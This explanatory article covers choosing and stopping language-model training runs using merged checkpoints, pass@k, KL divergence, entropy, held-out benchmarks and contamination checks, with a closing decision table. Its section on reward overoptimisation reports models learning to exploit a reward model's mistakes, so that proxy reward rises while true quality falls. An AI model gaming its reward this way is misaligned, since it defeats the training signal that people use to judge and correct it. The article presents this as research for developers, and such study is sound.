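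*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines checkpoint merging with pass@k, which reduces the noise from sampling answers. It uses the merged model only for testing, and training continues from the original weights. When a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters was tested on four mathematics and coding benchmarks, the later of two checkpoints scored higher in about 83% of pairs with ordinary testing, and in about 90% with five merged checkpoints and 16 attempts per problem. Frequent drops in score during a healthy run are mostly noise, but a model can really get worse at something during training, so a smoother curve is not always more accurate.

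In another experiment, more relevant to choosing a base model, they trained 12 small models in different ways, ranked them, fine-tuned them all identically and ranked them again. When the first ranking was based on one attempt per problem, half of the 66 pairs changed order after fine-tuning, so it predicted the final order no better than chance. With pass@16, only 15 pairs changed order. The sample was small, as were the models, but the result suggests that base-model tests have a poor record partly because of how developers run them. Zeng and colleagues found that perplexity also has a poor record among models of the same size.

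Pass@k doesn't suit multiple-choice tests. With four options, four independent random guesses have a 68% chance of including the right answer. On a Chinese multiple-choice test, Wang and colleagues found that pass@4 tracked training progress much less well than ordinary testing did.

Developers can also merge checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate when they test a model partway through training. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues lowered the learning rate in a separate branch of the run at regular intervals and tested the result. Doing this for the larger model would have taken too much compute, so they averaged four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart.

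Averaging the weights of separate training runs can produce a model good enough to keep. The team trained the larger model twice on the same high-quality data after pre-training, with different random seeds, and averaged the weights. On one set of reworded arithmetic problems, the averaged model scored about 5 points higher than the first model and 2 points higher than the second. The team also briefly instruction-tuned candidate models before choosing a data mix for this stage. Between the first and third mixes they reported, the base model's average score rose by 1.0 point, but the fine-tuned model's rose by only 0.1. The fifth mix improved both scores by more than 2 points over the first.

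### Stopping after pre-training

During fine-tuning, held-out loss can rise while answers improve. This makes it an unreliable basis for early stopping, even though early stopping would seem most useful there because runs are short and data often repeat. For this reason, OpenAI chose its supervised InstructGPT models by reward-model score, and LIMA's developers picked checkpoints by hand. Ettinger and colleagues trained for two epochs to avoid overfitting, tried several learning rates, compared the results on their benchmarks, then asked the best candidates a set of questions and read the answers. Their final model was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

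The best number of epochs depends heavily on how much data there is, so it makes little sense to copy the number from one project to another. One team got much better results from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after 16 or more epochs, but it used at most 51,200 examples. The Olmo 3 developers trained for two epochs on about 2.3 million examples, including many different solutions to the same problems.

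The next stage for Olmo 3 was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Stopping early was important here too. The developers tuned the number of pairs, like the learning rate, and made one pass over them.

In reinforcement learning, the training curve is the average reward, and developers usually watch two other quantities alongside it. The first is the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far training has moved the model. At a divergence of 10 nats, a typical answer from the trained model is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the starting one. The second is entropy, and a rapid fall in it can mean that the model will soon stop finding new solutions.

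Neither entropy nor KL divergence measures model quality. After DPO, Olmo 3 had lower entropy than after supervised fine-tuning, but it solved more competition problems at every number of attempts up to 32. It was also the better starting point for reinforcement learning, so rejecting it for its low entropy would have led to a worse model. The developers also removed the usual KL penalty and did not find that training became unstable.

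Reinforcement learning for the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model stopped after 750 steps. After releasing the model, the team continued the run for another 21 days, to 2,300 steps. Scores rose from 72.5% to 78.1% on AIME 2025 and from 47.6% to 68.1% on a test of following precise instructions. The AlpacaEval score for general answers fell from 74.2% to 69.1%, so no single stopping point was best for all three. The team stopped when it ran out of computation, while overall performance was still improving.

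### When the new metric fails too

Training against a reward model for too long can teach a language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this reward overoptimisation in 2022. Measuring real human preferences throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. The smaller models' reward kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the change in that score closely followed a simple formula:

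true score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the formula gives:

| KL divergence (nats) | True score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 144 | 0.07 |

The best stopping point was about 20 nats from the starting model, but the reward curve did not show it. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the true score declined. A KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, so in these experiments it worked much like early stopping.

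In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Quality often began to fall before the end of the first pass over the data. The Olmo 3 developers likewise found that DPO training has to stop early.

Even a reward that a program can check measures only part of what people want. When Ettinger and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format, the model got better at following them but worse at general conversation. Training on a mix of tasks avoided this. The mixed run had a lower training reward in each area than runs trained only on that area, but it did as well or better on the tests. Training reward would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between these runs, just as training loss is for choosing a fine-tuned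 model.

Benchmarks can also fail when their questions leak into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program to find and remove such text, then trained one model on the cleaned data and another on the original. The model trained on the original data scored substantially higher on some tests, including two of reading comprehension. Part of the difference may have been real learning, because the cleaning also removed more than 60,000 legitimate practice examples for one of the tests. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked completely, but the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher on it, possibly because the leaked questions had a different format from the test.

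Overuse of a test is harder to detect than leaked questions, because it can happen without any leak. If a developer compares ten equally good checkpoints on a test with a standard deviation of 1.48 points, the winner's score will on average be about 2.3 points too high. Repeating this for every decision in a project gradually fits the model to the tests. For this reason, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) recommends keeping some benchmarks out of all development decisions and naming them in the final report. Most of the improvement in OLMo 2 carried over to its unseen tests. The Olmo 3 team set aside four benchmarks for its base models and did not run them until release.

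### Choosing a measure for each decision

The table is for developers who have already removed test questions from the training data and kept separate tests for the final check.

| Decision | Suitable measure | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data mix | Bits per byte on correct answers, or predictions along expert solutions, using small models | Needs good reference answers, and the best mix can change with model size |
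| Length of pre-training | Forecast loss and task scores, weighed against training and serving costs | Can miss damage that appears only after fine-tuning or quantization |
| Base checkpoint | Task scores after merging recent checkpoints, repeated after a short fine-tuning run | Takes a lot of computation, and noise can hide small differences |
| SFT epochs | Accuracy or preference ratings for a finished model; pass@k and held-out loss if reinforcement learning follows | Raters can reward style over substance, and pass@k is expensive for long answers |
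| End of reinforcement learning | Several tests that are not part of the reward, with KL divergence and entropy as warning signs | Tests can disagree about when to stop, and repeated use makes their scores too optimistic |
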